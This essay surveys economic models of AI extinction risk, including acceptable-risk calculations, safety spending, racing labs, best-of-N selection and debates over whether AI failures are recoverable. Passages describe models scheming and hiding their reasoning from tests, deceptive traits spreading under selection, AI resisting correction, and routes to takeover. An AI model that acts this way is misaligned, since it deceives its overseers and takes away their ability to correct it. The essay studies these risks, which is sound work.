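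The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have better lives to lose and less use for extra money. The right side is 10 with these numbers. If a year of life is worth 6 today, the planner runs AI until that value reaches 10.

| Curvature γ | Years of AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
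| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 125% | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The first row matches the result that surprised Jones, in which the planner accepts a one in three chance of killing everyone in return for consumption more than 50 times as high. But if the yearly risk doubles to 2 percent, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so even this planner never switches AI on. Doubling one input changes the answer from 40 years to none, which makes it a poor basis for policy. Jones presents the models as a way to understand the trade-off, not as a source of exact answers.

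In later slides, Jones (2025) replaces the yearly hazard with a single chance of extinction. The limit is again 33 percent with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and drops to about 2 percent when the utility function is more curved.

People would accept a much higher extinction risk if AI also lengthened lives. Gilson reports that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4 percent to 25 percent or more. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose 1 percent of people die each year and everyone discounts future years by another 1 percent. A life is then worth 50 years of present utility (1/0.02). Halving the death rate raises this to about 67 years (1/0.015), which would justify a 25 percent risk even if nobody became richer. Extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does, because each one adds a full year's utility.

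The limit also depends on whose preferences the planner uses. Jones suggests that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. People in poor countries might also accept more, because an extra thousand dollars means more to them.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it as given that companies will develop AI and asks how much income people should give up to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

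s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk when safety spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests an effectiveness of at least 0.01, a risk of 1 percent, and a value of life of 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives 1.8 percent of GDP.

His full model gives much larger numbers. In the main case, there is a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, with no weight on future generations.

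That figure, from a draft of March 2025, looks too high given the paper's own value of life. Ten years of such spending would cost about $134,000 a person and, by the model's formula, cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The draft seems to measure income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years. If both were measured in years, the main case would justify no spending, while 15.8 percent of GDP would be the right share for a 10 percent risk and about 8 percent for a 5 percent risk. The argument for heavy spending therefore still holds for anyone who accepts AI researchers' median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, which Jones also cites.

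### Scenarios of doom and abundance

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the danger into steps. Transformative AI, which can do all economically valuable work better than people, arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the main decisions in society with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, the AI may still resist correction when its goals later turn out to be wrong, with probability p₄. The chance of doom, meaning extinction or permanent loss of human control, is

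p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If every step has a probability of 50 percent, this comes to about 19 percent.

In their model, only a takeover brings explosive growth, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The planner compares a safe world that grows by 1.75 percent a year with a risky one that grows much faster. In their central case, growth after takeover is 30 percent a year, the planner discounts the future at 3 percent, and γ is 1.5. With these values, she would accept at most a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction.

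Their limits fall much faster as curvature increases than those in Jones's model. The table compares them with the limits the same calculation gives when a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today.

| Curvature γ | Limit in Growiec and Prettner's model | Limit if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The gap arises because they set utility to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much. At that level of consumption, someone with a γ of 2 already has almost the maximum utility, so growth can add almost nothing. This choice of zero point also makes a year of life worth more than 400 years' consumption when γ is 1.5. The official American figure implies about 4.5 years' consumption, if a typical person has 40 years left. Their result that almost any risk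 is too high therefore depends heavily on an extreme value of life as well as on curvature.

Growiec and Prettner also ask what people would pay to remove the danger. Even with logarithmic utility, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year forever to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption growing at 30 percent a year makes up an eightfold loss in about seven years. If the chances of immediate misalignment and of later resistance to correction are each 1 percent, people would still give up about 25 percent of their consumption. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent far less, about $50 million, on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

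They warn that these models use one number, γ, to describe both how people spread consumption over their lives and how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Economists have evidence about the first but very little about the second.

### The deaths that delay would not prevent

Everyone alive today will eventually die without better medicine, which the planner's comparison of AI with a safe alternative has so far left out. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He is responding in part to the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

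Bostrom adopts a person-affecting stance, which counts only the effects on people who already exist. Suppose they have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. In his simplest model, launching it is worthwhile if it raises their life expectancy, which it does as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. The limit is lower if later years matter less than earlier ones, and would be 83 percent if the value of a life grew with the square root of its length. Bostrom's more detailed models allow for this and for progress in safety research, and he still finds that high risks are often worth accepting.

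About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the population. If superintelligence could save nearly all of them, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by about the same proportion, for example from 80 percent to 80.6 percent. In Bostrom's models, the best policy is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Giving extra weight to the worst off supports even less delay, presumably because the old and ill cannot wait.

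The same arithmetic can support a long delay. Gan's earlier model assumed that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent. The pause would more than double existing people's chance of survival, and fewer than 1 percent of them would die during it. How fast safety research reduces the risk therefore matters more to existing people than how long they wait.

The most serious objection is that the calculation leaves out future generations. Let W be their total value, measured in multiples of the 40 years that existing people have left. If future generations would exist without superintelligence and would gain nothing from it, launching is worthwhile only if

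p < 34/(35 + W).

The limit is 97 percent when W is zero, 25 percent when W is 100, and 0.3 percent when W is 10,000. Superintelligence might also protect later generations from other dangers, which would raise these limits. Even so, a modest concern for the future can reverse Bostrom's conclusion. The phrase "everyone dies" does not distinguish between people dying one by one, with descendants to follow them, and humanity ending.

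Many existing people also want their children to live happily, or the world to continue, after they die. Bostrom agrees that concern for children favours a longer wait, though concern for ageing parents favours a shorter one. Other critics object to adding up years of life, because on that measure killing 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years is about as good as doing nothing. Bostrom replies that his later models account for how benefits are distributed.

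Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom says he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, only that it may be part of a better view. He also sets aside which timing would minimise extinction risk. The paper makes a good case for counting the victims of delay, but its limits on risk apply only to someone who gives everyone else almost no weight.

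### One-off and continuing risks

These models disagree about how often people run the risk.

| Model | When the danger arises |
|---|---|
| Jones on growth | Every year that AI is in use |
| Jones on spending | Once, after about ten years |
| Growiec and Prettner | At takeover, at a later date, or continuously |
| Bostrom | Mainly at launch, on a date people choose |

Growiec and Prettner's central planner accepts a one-off risk of up to 0.28 percent, but no more than about 0.009 percent a year if the hazard continues forever. The discount rate ρ connects the two limits, because a permanent yearly hazard m has the same effect as adding m to ρ, and so removes m/(ρ + m) of the future's value. With ρ at 3 percent and m at 0.009 percent, that is about 0.3 percent, nearly the same as the one-off limit. A more patient planner with a discount rate of 0.2 percent would accept a yearly hazard only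 about 1/500 as large as her one-off limit.

Discounting also makes permanent hazards look harmless. An extinction risk of 0.009 percent a year gives humanity an even chance of dying out within about 8,000 years. But at a discount rate of 3 percent, everything more than 196 years away counts for only 0.28 percent of the total. The central planner would even accept certain extinction if it were at least 196 years away. Someone who puts survival first would reject this, and could reasonably ask why people born in two centuries should matter so little.

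A risk limit calculated for a single release is also unsafe to apply to each release in a series. If γ is 2 and a planner accepts an 8 percent risk for each of ten releases, the total risk is 57 percent. The first release might bring the jump in growth that justified the risk, but the next nine can't all bring the same jump. In Jones's model, growth stays at 10 percent, but each year that growth is worth less and the life at stake is worth more. A planner who weighs risk correctly must therefore recalculate the limit before each release, counting only the gains that release would add.

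### Who sets the price

A planner who cares about everyone would count all the gains and losses, but developers choose for themselves. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival would accept higher risks. Spreading safety techniques may then fail to reduce the danger, because an actor that would otherwise have waited could decide to deploy once its system is safer.

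Competition can make developers accept even worse gambles. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all human cognitive work. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and creates a prize V, of which the second player gets a share S. Otherwise both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are

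leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever the prize exceeds

I/((1 − 2S)π).

But the leader makes an expected profit only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region. Suppose I is 1, the chance of success is 0.9, S is 0.2 and D is 50. The first threshold is 1/(0.6 × 0.9), or about 1.9, and the second is 6/(0.8 × 0.9), or about 8.3. If the prize is worth 5, the leader expects to lose 2.4 and the follower 4.1. Each player would rather deploy than let the other do it, although both would be better off if neither did. Doubling D to 100 raises the second threshold to 15.3 and leaves the first unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

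A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the prize reached 12.2. Even a firm that deployed only when it expected a profit would deploy too soon, because it would ignore its rival's losses from a catastrophe.

Tan's result requires each player to believe the other will deploy. If a firm trusts its rival to wait, waiting yields zero and deploying loses 2.4, so mutual restraint is stable. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar conclusion in 2025 for players deciding whether to start a race, but Tan assumes the race is already under way. The suicide region is therefore a problem of trust as much as of incentives, and reliable monitoring could help. Tan agrees it would help while both sides are far from deployment, but expects a final sprint once one of them gets close to deploying.

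Firms that distrust each other's safety standards have another reason to hurry. Suppose the winner takes the whole prize, and each firm thinks its own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 85 percent chance. With D at 50, deploying first seems to each firm to reduce expected damage by 2.5. Since deployment costs 1, each firm would deploy even if the prize were worthless.

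Tan proposes making the leader bear more of the loss or keep less of the prize. A firm could post money that it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. In a winner-takes-all race, the amount would have to be 2D, twice the loss from a global catastrophe, to match the planner's threshold. No firm could post that much, though a smaller sum would still discourage some deployments. Sharing the prize would also work. In the example, the second player would need about 45 percent of it instead of 20 percent.

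In Tan's model, the risk is the same whichever player deploys, so a firm can't reduce it by holding back. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab's speed adds to the danger. Three labs choose how much computing power to spend on improving AI. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, and labs that finish earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

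Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept the delay. Labs acting together would require a reduction of 0.25 percentage points to make up for receiving their profits a month later. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, which triples the requirement to 0.75. Fear of losing the prize adds 7.5, for a total of about 8.3 percentage points.

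| Arrangement | Length of the race to top-expert AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three competing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Competing labs, but speed wins no prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |

Judging by the table, the prize accounts for 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. If Gan instead makes each lab count all the hazard it adds but leaves the prize in place, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 percent, and the prize accounts for only 39 percent of the difference. The prize and the uncounted hazard strengthen each other's effects, so neither percentage alone describes the prize's importance. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the prize accounts on average for less than half of the difference.

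Gan assumed that competing labs would put half their computing power into improving AI and then worked out how strong the contest must be to make them do so, so these numbers aren't evidence that real labs are racing for a prize. The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If one lab alone slows to the common pace, the others slow only a little, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. If every lab raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs respond by racing faster, and the risk falls to about 54 percent. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan therefore expects it to do little to slow the race.

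Even labs that followed a common rule would judge the risk by their own gains and losses. Gan's calculation includes the labs' profits and the loss of their businesses, but not the benefits to customers or the deaths of everyone else.

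## The case for seeking variance

Variance lowers typical growth when results compound, but it helps a developer who can keep the good results and throw away the bad ones. It can also help someone who will probably lose anyway, because they have little left to lose.

### Keeping the best of many

Suppose a developer trains N systems from one recipe and their quality follows a bell curve. She tests them all, releases the best one and deletes the rest. The expected quality of the released system is

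mean + standard deviation × M(N),

where M(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, compares ways to work out M(N), which has no exact general formula. It is about 1.5 for 10 draws and 2.5 for 100.

Because M(N) multiplies the standard deviation, a more erratic recipe can be better despite a lower average. Suppose a steady recipe has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an erratic one has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. A developer who trains only one system should use the steady recipe. If she can choose the best of 10, her best system will score 2.1 on average with the erratic recipe and 1.5 with the steady one. With 100 systems, the averages are 4.0 and 2.5.

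The bell curve is symmetrical, so the worst of N draws is, on average, as far below the mean as the best is above it. If every system takes effect before anyone can judge it, and one bad system is enough to do the damage, the worst draw decides the outcome. Higher variance makes that draw worse, so it hurts everyone in this case, even though it helped the selective developer.

Selection therefore works only if failures are visible in testing, harmless until the developer discards the system, and not hidden by the measure she uses to select. The last column of the table shows what happens if each system has a 0.1 percent chance of causing ruin during testing.

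| Systems trained | Expected best | Expected worst | Chance of ruin during testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 1.0% |
| 100 | +2.5 | −2.5 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | +3.2 | −3.2 | 63% |

The gain from selection grows very slowly with N. *From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 paper on best-of-N selection, gives √(2 ln N) as an upper bound on M(N). The risk grows almost in proportion to N at first. Going from 100 systems to 1,000 adds about 0.7 standard deviations of quality and more than 50 percentage points of risk.

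Testing may also miss the failures that matter most. One such failure is scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites evidence from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, that scheming can increase during training and then stop being visible. The model may stop writing down its reasoning, or learn to word it innocently. Other bad behaviour may appear only after release, when the model encounters situations unlike those in its training.

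### When the score misleads

An imperfect test can still be useful. If scores and true quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, the expected quality of the top scorer among N candidates is r × M(N) standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, the top scorer among 100 is on average 1.25 standard deviations better than the mean. The top scorer is probably not the best of the 100, though, and Gwern notes that the chance of picking the true best falls towards 1/N as N grows.

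This result fails if bad systems' scores vary more than good systems' scores. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study a language model that answers a question many times while a second model scores the answers and picks the one with the highest score. The scores of right answers and of wrong answers each follow a bell curve. With two answers, selection helps if right answers score higher on average, but with a very large number, the top score almost always comes from the group with the larger spread. If wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy falls to zero as the number of answers grows.

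The best wrong score catches up with the best right one at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_R − μ_W)² / 2(σ_W − σ_R)²],

where μ is the mean score, σ the standard deviation, and R and W stand for right and wrong. Suppose right answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula gives about 7 answers. It is a rough approximation that runs low here, because the exact expected maxima meet at about 27 answers of each kind. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.25, they would meet at about 18,000 of each kind. A developer would need to know both spreads quite precisely to know when to stop.

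Yano and colleagues propose estimating them from the scores alone. Their method splits the scores into two groups and assumes that the group with the higher average contains the right answers. That assumption would fail for systems that are good at looking safe. Their results also come from the answers of one model, and would apply to separately trained models only if the scores of dangerous models varied more than those of safe ones.

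*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example in which the score overrates some rare, bad outputs. Selection by score first raises true quality from 0.31 to about 0.68. As the batch size N increases further, the overrated outputs appear in almost every batch, and true quality falls towards 0.10. If the score overrates a common output instead, selection lowers true quality from the start.

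*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) offers some theoretical reassurance. Best-of-N selection moves a model away from its usual behaviour by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of N, which prevents the most severe failures of this kind if extreme scores are rare enough. However, this does not make a poor measure informative. In one experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained a language model on answers they had selected from up to 16 candidates. Higher-scoring candidates were not systematically more or less aligned, and using no selection gave the best or nearly the best results.

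Repeated selection can make the problem worse. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates a population of models in which those that score well on an alignment test contribute more to the next generation. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a true value. Deceptive beliefs are harmful but score as well as good ones, while neutral beliefs score lower. When 10 percent of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive group, about 32 percent of the final ones were harmful but scored well. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since some beliefs from the neutral group were also harmful but scored well. Still, deceptive beliefs can spread this way because selecting on test scores removes neutral beliefs but doesn't separate deceptive beliefs from good ones.

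### The right to decline

Selection is valuable because it gives the developer an option, which is a right to do something without an obligation to do it. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. A developer who can find out which it is and decline to release a bad one expects to gain 5. If the possible values are +20 and −20, she expects to gain 10. Financial options are likewise more valuable when the share price is more volatile, because the holder can let the option lapse if the price moves the wrong way.

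A developer who has already committed to the release has an expected gain of zero whether the spread of outcomes is narrow or wide, so the wider spread does not benefit her. Higher variance therefore makes an option more valuable only while she can still decline the release. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that define it, permanently ends the option because other people can keep copies.

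A faulty test weakens the option. Suppose half of all systems are bad, a good release brings 20 and a bad release costs 1,000. If the test approves every good system but misses a share m of the bad ones, the expected gain is

0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × m × 1,000 = 10 − 500m.

The developer gains on average only if the test misses fewer than 2 percent of bad systems. At a miss rate of 1 percent she expects to gain 5, and at 5 percent she expects to lose 15. Doubling both the possible gain and the possible loss doubles these expected results, so the extra variance helps her on average only if the miss rate is below 2 percent.

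Companies can also have an option that society lacks, because their shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much damage a release does. A wider spread of outcomes can therefore raise the value of their shares, while the people who would suffer the damage cannot opt out.

### Bold play

A gambler who is likely to lose everything anyway also has a limit on her losses. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied this situation in the 1960s. In their example, as Shepp (2009) recounts it, a gambler owes money to the mafia, who will kill her unless she repays it in full, so ending the night one dollar short is as bad as ending it with nothing. She has some of the money and is in a casino where every bet is unfavourable.

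Suppose she has $10, needs $20, and can bet any amount at even money. She could play boldly by staking everything at once, or timidly by betting $1 at a time. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, derives the timid player's chances. Let p be the chance of winning a bet, q = 1 − p, and f(x) the chance of reaching $20 from $x. After one bet she has either a dollar more or a dollar less, so

f(x) = p f(x + 1) + q f(x − 1).

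Rearranging shows that each extra dollar raises her chance by q/p times as much as the dollar before it. Adding up the increases, with f(0) = 0 and f(20) = 1, gives

f(x) = [(q/p)^x − 1] / [(q/p)^20 − 1].

At a 45 percent chance of winning, q/p is about 1.22 and f(10) is about 12 percent. The same method works for other bet sizes if she counts her money in units of one bet.

| Size of each bet | Chance of reaching $20 if she wins 45% of bets | Chance if she wins 55% |
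|---|---|---|
| $10 | 45% | 55% |
| $5 | 40% | 60% |
| $2 | 27% | 73% |
| $1 | 12% | 88% |
| 10 cents | about 1 in 500 million | almost certain |

When she has a 45 percent chance of winning each bet, the casino keeps an average of 10 cents of every dollar she stakes. The bold player stakes $10 once and loses $1 on average. The timid player stakes $1 at a time, makes about 76 bets before she reaches $20 or goes broke, and loses an average of $7.63. At 55 percent she has the advantage, so she wants to stake as much in total as possible by making many small bets.

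Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are unfavourable, although others can equal it. In longer games, the bold player stakes everything she has or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less. If the gambler with $10 needed $80, bold play would require her to win three bets in a row, which has a 9 percent chance. With $1 bets, her chance would be less than one in a million.

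*Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2004) sets out limits to the theorem. If the casino caps the size of bets, staking as much as it allows is not always best. Bold play is also not always best if the chance of winning depends on how much money the gambler has. The second exception matters for AI because the chance of success may rise as safety research accumulates.

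### Bold play with civilization

Start-up founders have a similar rule of thumb. A company that will run out of money before it breaks even should take risks that a secure company should avoid. The founder of FedEx is said to have taken the company's last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack, enough to pay a $24,000 fuel bill. This example is subject to survivorship bias, since companies whose founders gambled this way and lost are presumably less well known.

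For AI, the argument starts from the belief that humanity is unlikely to survive on its present path. If the chance of survival is 1 percent, a risky plan with a 10 percent chance of success makes survival ten times as likely, even though the plan will probably fail. Someone who puts survival first should favour the plan too. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery has the same structure.

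In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts for the sake of argument Yudkowsky's view that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a workable strategy. In card games, an out is a card that would let a losing player win, and a player who needs one should play as if it will come. Ladish wants people to approach AI risk the same way, because he finds Yudkowsky's talk of "dying with dignity" demotivating.

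Ladish's version is much milder than staking everything on one bet. He warns against assuming that an unlikely clever scheme will work, and says people might spend most of their time looking for outs. They could search for alignment strategies, recruit talented researchers, or find policies that give everyone more time. None of these requires a gamble that could make matters worse.

Critics still worry that the metaphor could encourage reckless plans. In the discussion *Okay, but isn’t “playing to your outs” encouraging people to do crazy*, one commenter points out that card players know which cards would save them, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. People who bet on the one out they can see may destroy others they haven't noticed. The commenter adds that a plan that does huge damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem. Ladish considers this a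 legitimate concern, though he thinks people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly.

Another commenter raises the most important objection to bold play. One of the outs may be that the situation is less bad than it looks, and in that case a desperate gamble usually does worse than ordinary expected-value reasoning. Suppose the risky plan has a 10 percent chance of success, as before, but humanity's chance of surviving without it is uncertain. Someone who thinks that chance is 80 percent likely to be 1 percent and 20 percent likely to be 50 percent has an average estimate of 10.8 percent. That is higher than the plan's 10 percent, so she should reject the plan even though she thinks humanity is probably doomed.

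People disagree about this baseline by far more than that. *Success without dignity* describes how the present path might turn out well: aligning AI systems of roughly human level could prove easy and require few resources, and aligned systems might then greatly outnumber misaligned ones. If the risk were 5 to 10 percent, the range of median estimates in surveys of AI researchers, the risky plan would cut humanity's chance of survival from at least 90 percent to 10 percent. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no such estimate deserves much trust. This also undermines confidence that the present path is safe, but bold play requires reliable estimates for both the gamble and the baseline.

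Bold play also works badly when several people try it separately. If three companies each take an independent gamble with a 10 percent chance of success, and any failure would ruin everyone, the chance of surviving all three is one in a thousand. Competition may encourage such gambles. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* studies a two-player version of the casino game and finds an equilibrium in which the disadvantaged player bets boldly and the favoured one timidly. A company falling behind might likewise take risks that the leader would refuse, although a race to build AI has more than two possible outcomes.

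If the gambler in the casino mistakes a 55 percent game for a 45 percent one, she stakes everything and has a 55 percent chance of reaching $20 instead of 88 percent. The opposite mistake lowers her chance by the same 33 percentage points. But a gambler who starts cautiously can still switch to bold play. If the odds really are 45 percent, making a single $1 bet first lowers her chance of success only from 45 to 43 percent. She learns almost nothing about the odds from one bet, so waiting is worthwhile only if she can learn about them in some other way or improve them.

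## Whether AI failures can be recovered from

A gambler who loses one dollar out of ten can change her strategy before the next bet. An AI developer can do the same after a bad release, as long as the failure leaves people able to understand and fix it. Reasoning about repeated gambles applies to AI only to the extent that people can recover from failures in this way. Alexander's contrast between AI and leaded petrol in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* also depends on whether they can.

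Suppose each round is a release and 10 percent of releases fail seriously. If people can correct 99 percent of those failures, each release has a 0.1 percent chance of ruin, and the chance of surviving 100 releases is 90 percent. If they can correct only 90 percent, the chance of surviving falls to 37 percent, even though the failure rate is the same. The calculation assumes that the share of correctable failures stays constant as AI systems become more capable, and many disagreements about AI risk are over whether it will.

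### One war, many battles

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that humanity gets only one try at superintelligence, because a serious enough failure would leave nobody to try again. He compares the problem to two space missions and a war.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on the surface of Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio so that they could fix faults they had not foreseen. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky argues that the radio link let engineers correct many errors but did not change the underlying problem that nobody could go to the lander and fix it. When an error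 broke the link itself, they had no way to repair it. In AI, the tools people use to monitor, retrain and switch off a system play the same role as the antenna.

NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over 11 months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, knew the physics precisely and could test equipment on Earth, but no test there could have reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in space.

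France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, in 1929. Its generals left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to need three days to a week to get through, long enough for French troops to arrive. In May 1940 the Germans got through faster, and France fell before it could use what it had learned.

Yudkowsky uses the war to answer people who say that AI developers get many tries. French soldiers could lose many fights without France losing the war, but France had only one war to win. Similarly, a shoe company can redesign its shoes many times but usually fails as a company only once. He calls it a fallacy of composition to conclude that a project allows second chances because many of its parts do. Recovering from hundreds of failed training runs and dozens of bad releases would not show that a developer could recover from losing control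 of a superintelligence.

That argument is sound, but the three cases don't show how often one-shot projects fail, because Yudkowsky chose failures. Viking 1's landing and the German attack through the Ardennes were also one-shot projects, and both succeeded. The losses were also not final for everyone. Yudkowsky makes this point about the Mars Observer, which was a single shot for its managers but not for humanity. NASA flew other probes to Mars and the Allies liberated France because people outside the failed projects could carry on, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to do so.

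### When a try is critical

A critical try isn't necessarily dangerous. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* gives the example of someone sipping from a new bottle of water. If the water contains a deadly poison, she won't get to learn from her mistake, but she drinks it anyway because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising on similar problems with less at stake. Carlsmith therefore separates the claim that AI will involve a critical try from the claim that people cannot learn enough beforehand to pass it. Much of the worry comes from the second claim.

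Carlsmith places the critical try at the point where AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, people can no longer rely on the systems lacking the power to take over, and are safe only if the systems choose not to. He describes four forms of this advantage, which differ in how hard they would be to prevent.

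| Form of advantage | What would be enough to disempower humanity | Prospects of preventing it, according to Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over | Achievable if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each agent |
| Coordinated | A group of agents tries together | Harder, because people may need some agents to guard against others |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because keeping agents from coordinating is not enough |
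| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term form, because people have time to correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI system can ever take over. If they succeed, others can contain the loss when one system fails, so the round is no longer critical in the unilateral sense. He is less hopeful about avoiding the coordinated form, in which AI systems could take over by acting together, if AI development continues unabated. He also warns that people may not know when a critical try is under way, and that surviving one may only lead to another with a more powerful system.

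### How far lessons carry over

The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that there will be a critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he says Yudkowsky often slides from this claim to a much stronger one, that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano thinks researchers can learn a lot by building small models of alignment failures and by studying deception in systems too weak to get away with it. He also doubts that developers will ever have to make one large leap from weak systems to strong ones, because they can keep training as the systems gradually become more intelligent.

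Some of Christiano's other views make recovery look harder. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it. He expects little time between weak systems and very strong ones, and he thinks a catastrophe might well look like a sudden coup. He concludes that having a critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but has a smaller effect on the scientific problem.

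Yudkowsky denies ever thinking that earlier experience was useless, since the Mars Observer would have failed sooner without it. He objects that people must learn how to survive a system that could kill them by studying systems that can't, and a system's situation changes when it gains that power. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether he can be trusted with a billion, because he can work out when stealing is worthwhile. Gradual progress doesn't remove the problem if it is too fast for people to respond. The German army crossed the Ardennes one battalion at a time, but France could not rebuild its defences between battalions.

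The AI researcher Sam Marks, whose earlier criticism of Yudkowsky came up in the discussion of the essay, replied by describing something close to a series of rounds. In his account, each level of AI capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. People can reduce that chance by working with less capable systems first, for example by doing safety research on them, using them to do more of that research, and strengthening society's defences. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. The series ends either in catastrophe or when people hand over to AI systems that can manage the remaining risks.

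Marks and Yudkowsky disagree about how much the lessons from weaker systems reduce the risk of failing the critical try. If r is the chance of failing without any preparation, and t is the share of that risk that those lessons remove, the remaining risk is r(1 − t). When r is 90 percent, the remaining risk is 45 percent if t is 0.5, 9 percent if t is 0.9, and 0.9 percent if t is 0.99. Nobody in this debate thinks t is zero. One participant compared the dispute to a painter who asks whether she will sell enough paintings to pay the rent and is told that selling paintings brings in money. Marks agrees that the disagreement is about a quantity, and says the essay did not change his estimate of it.

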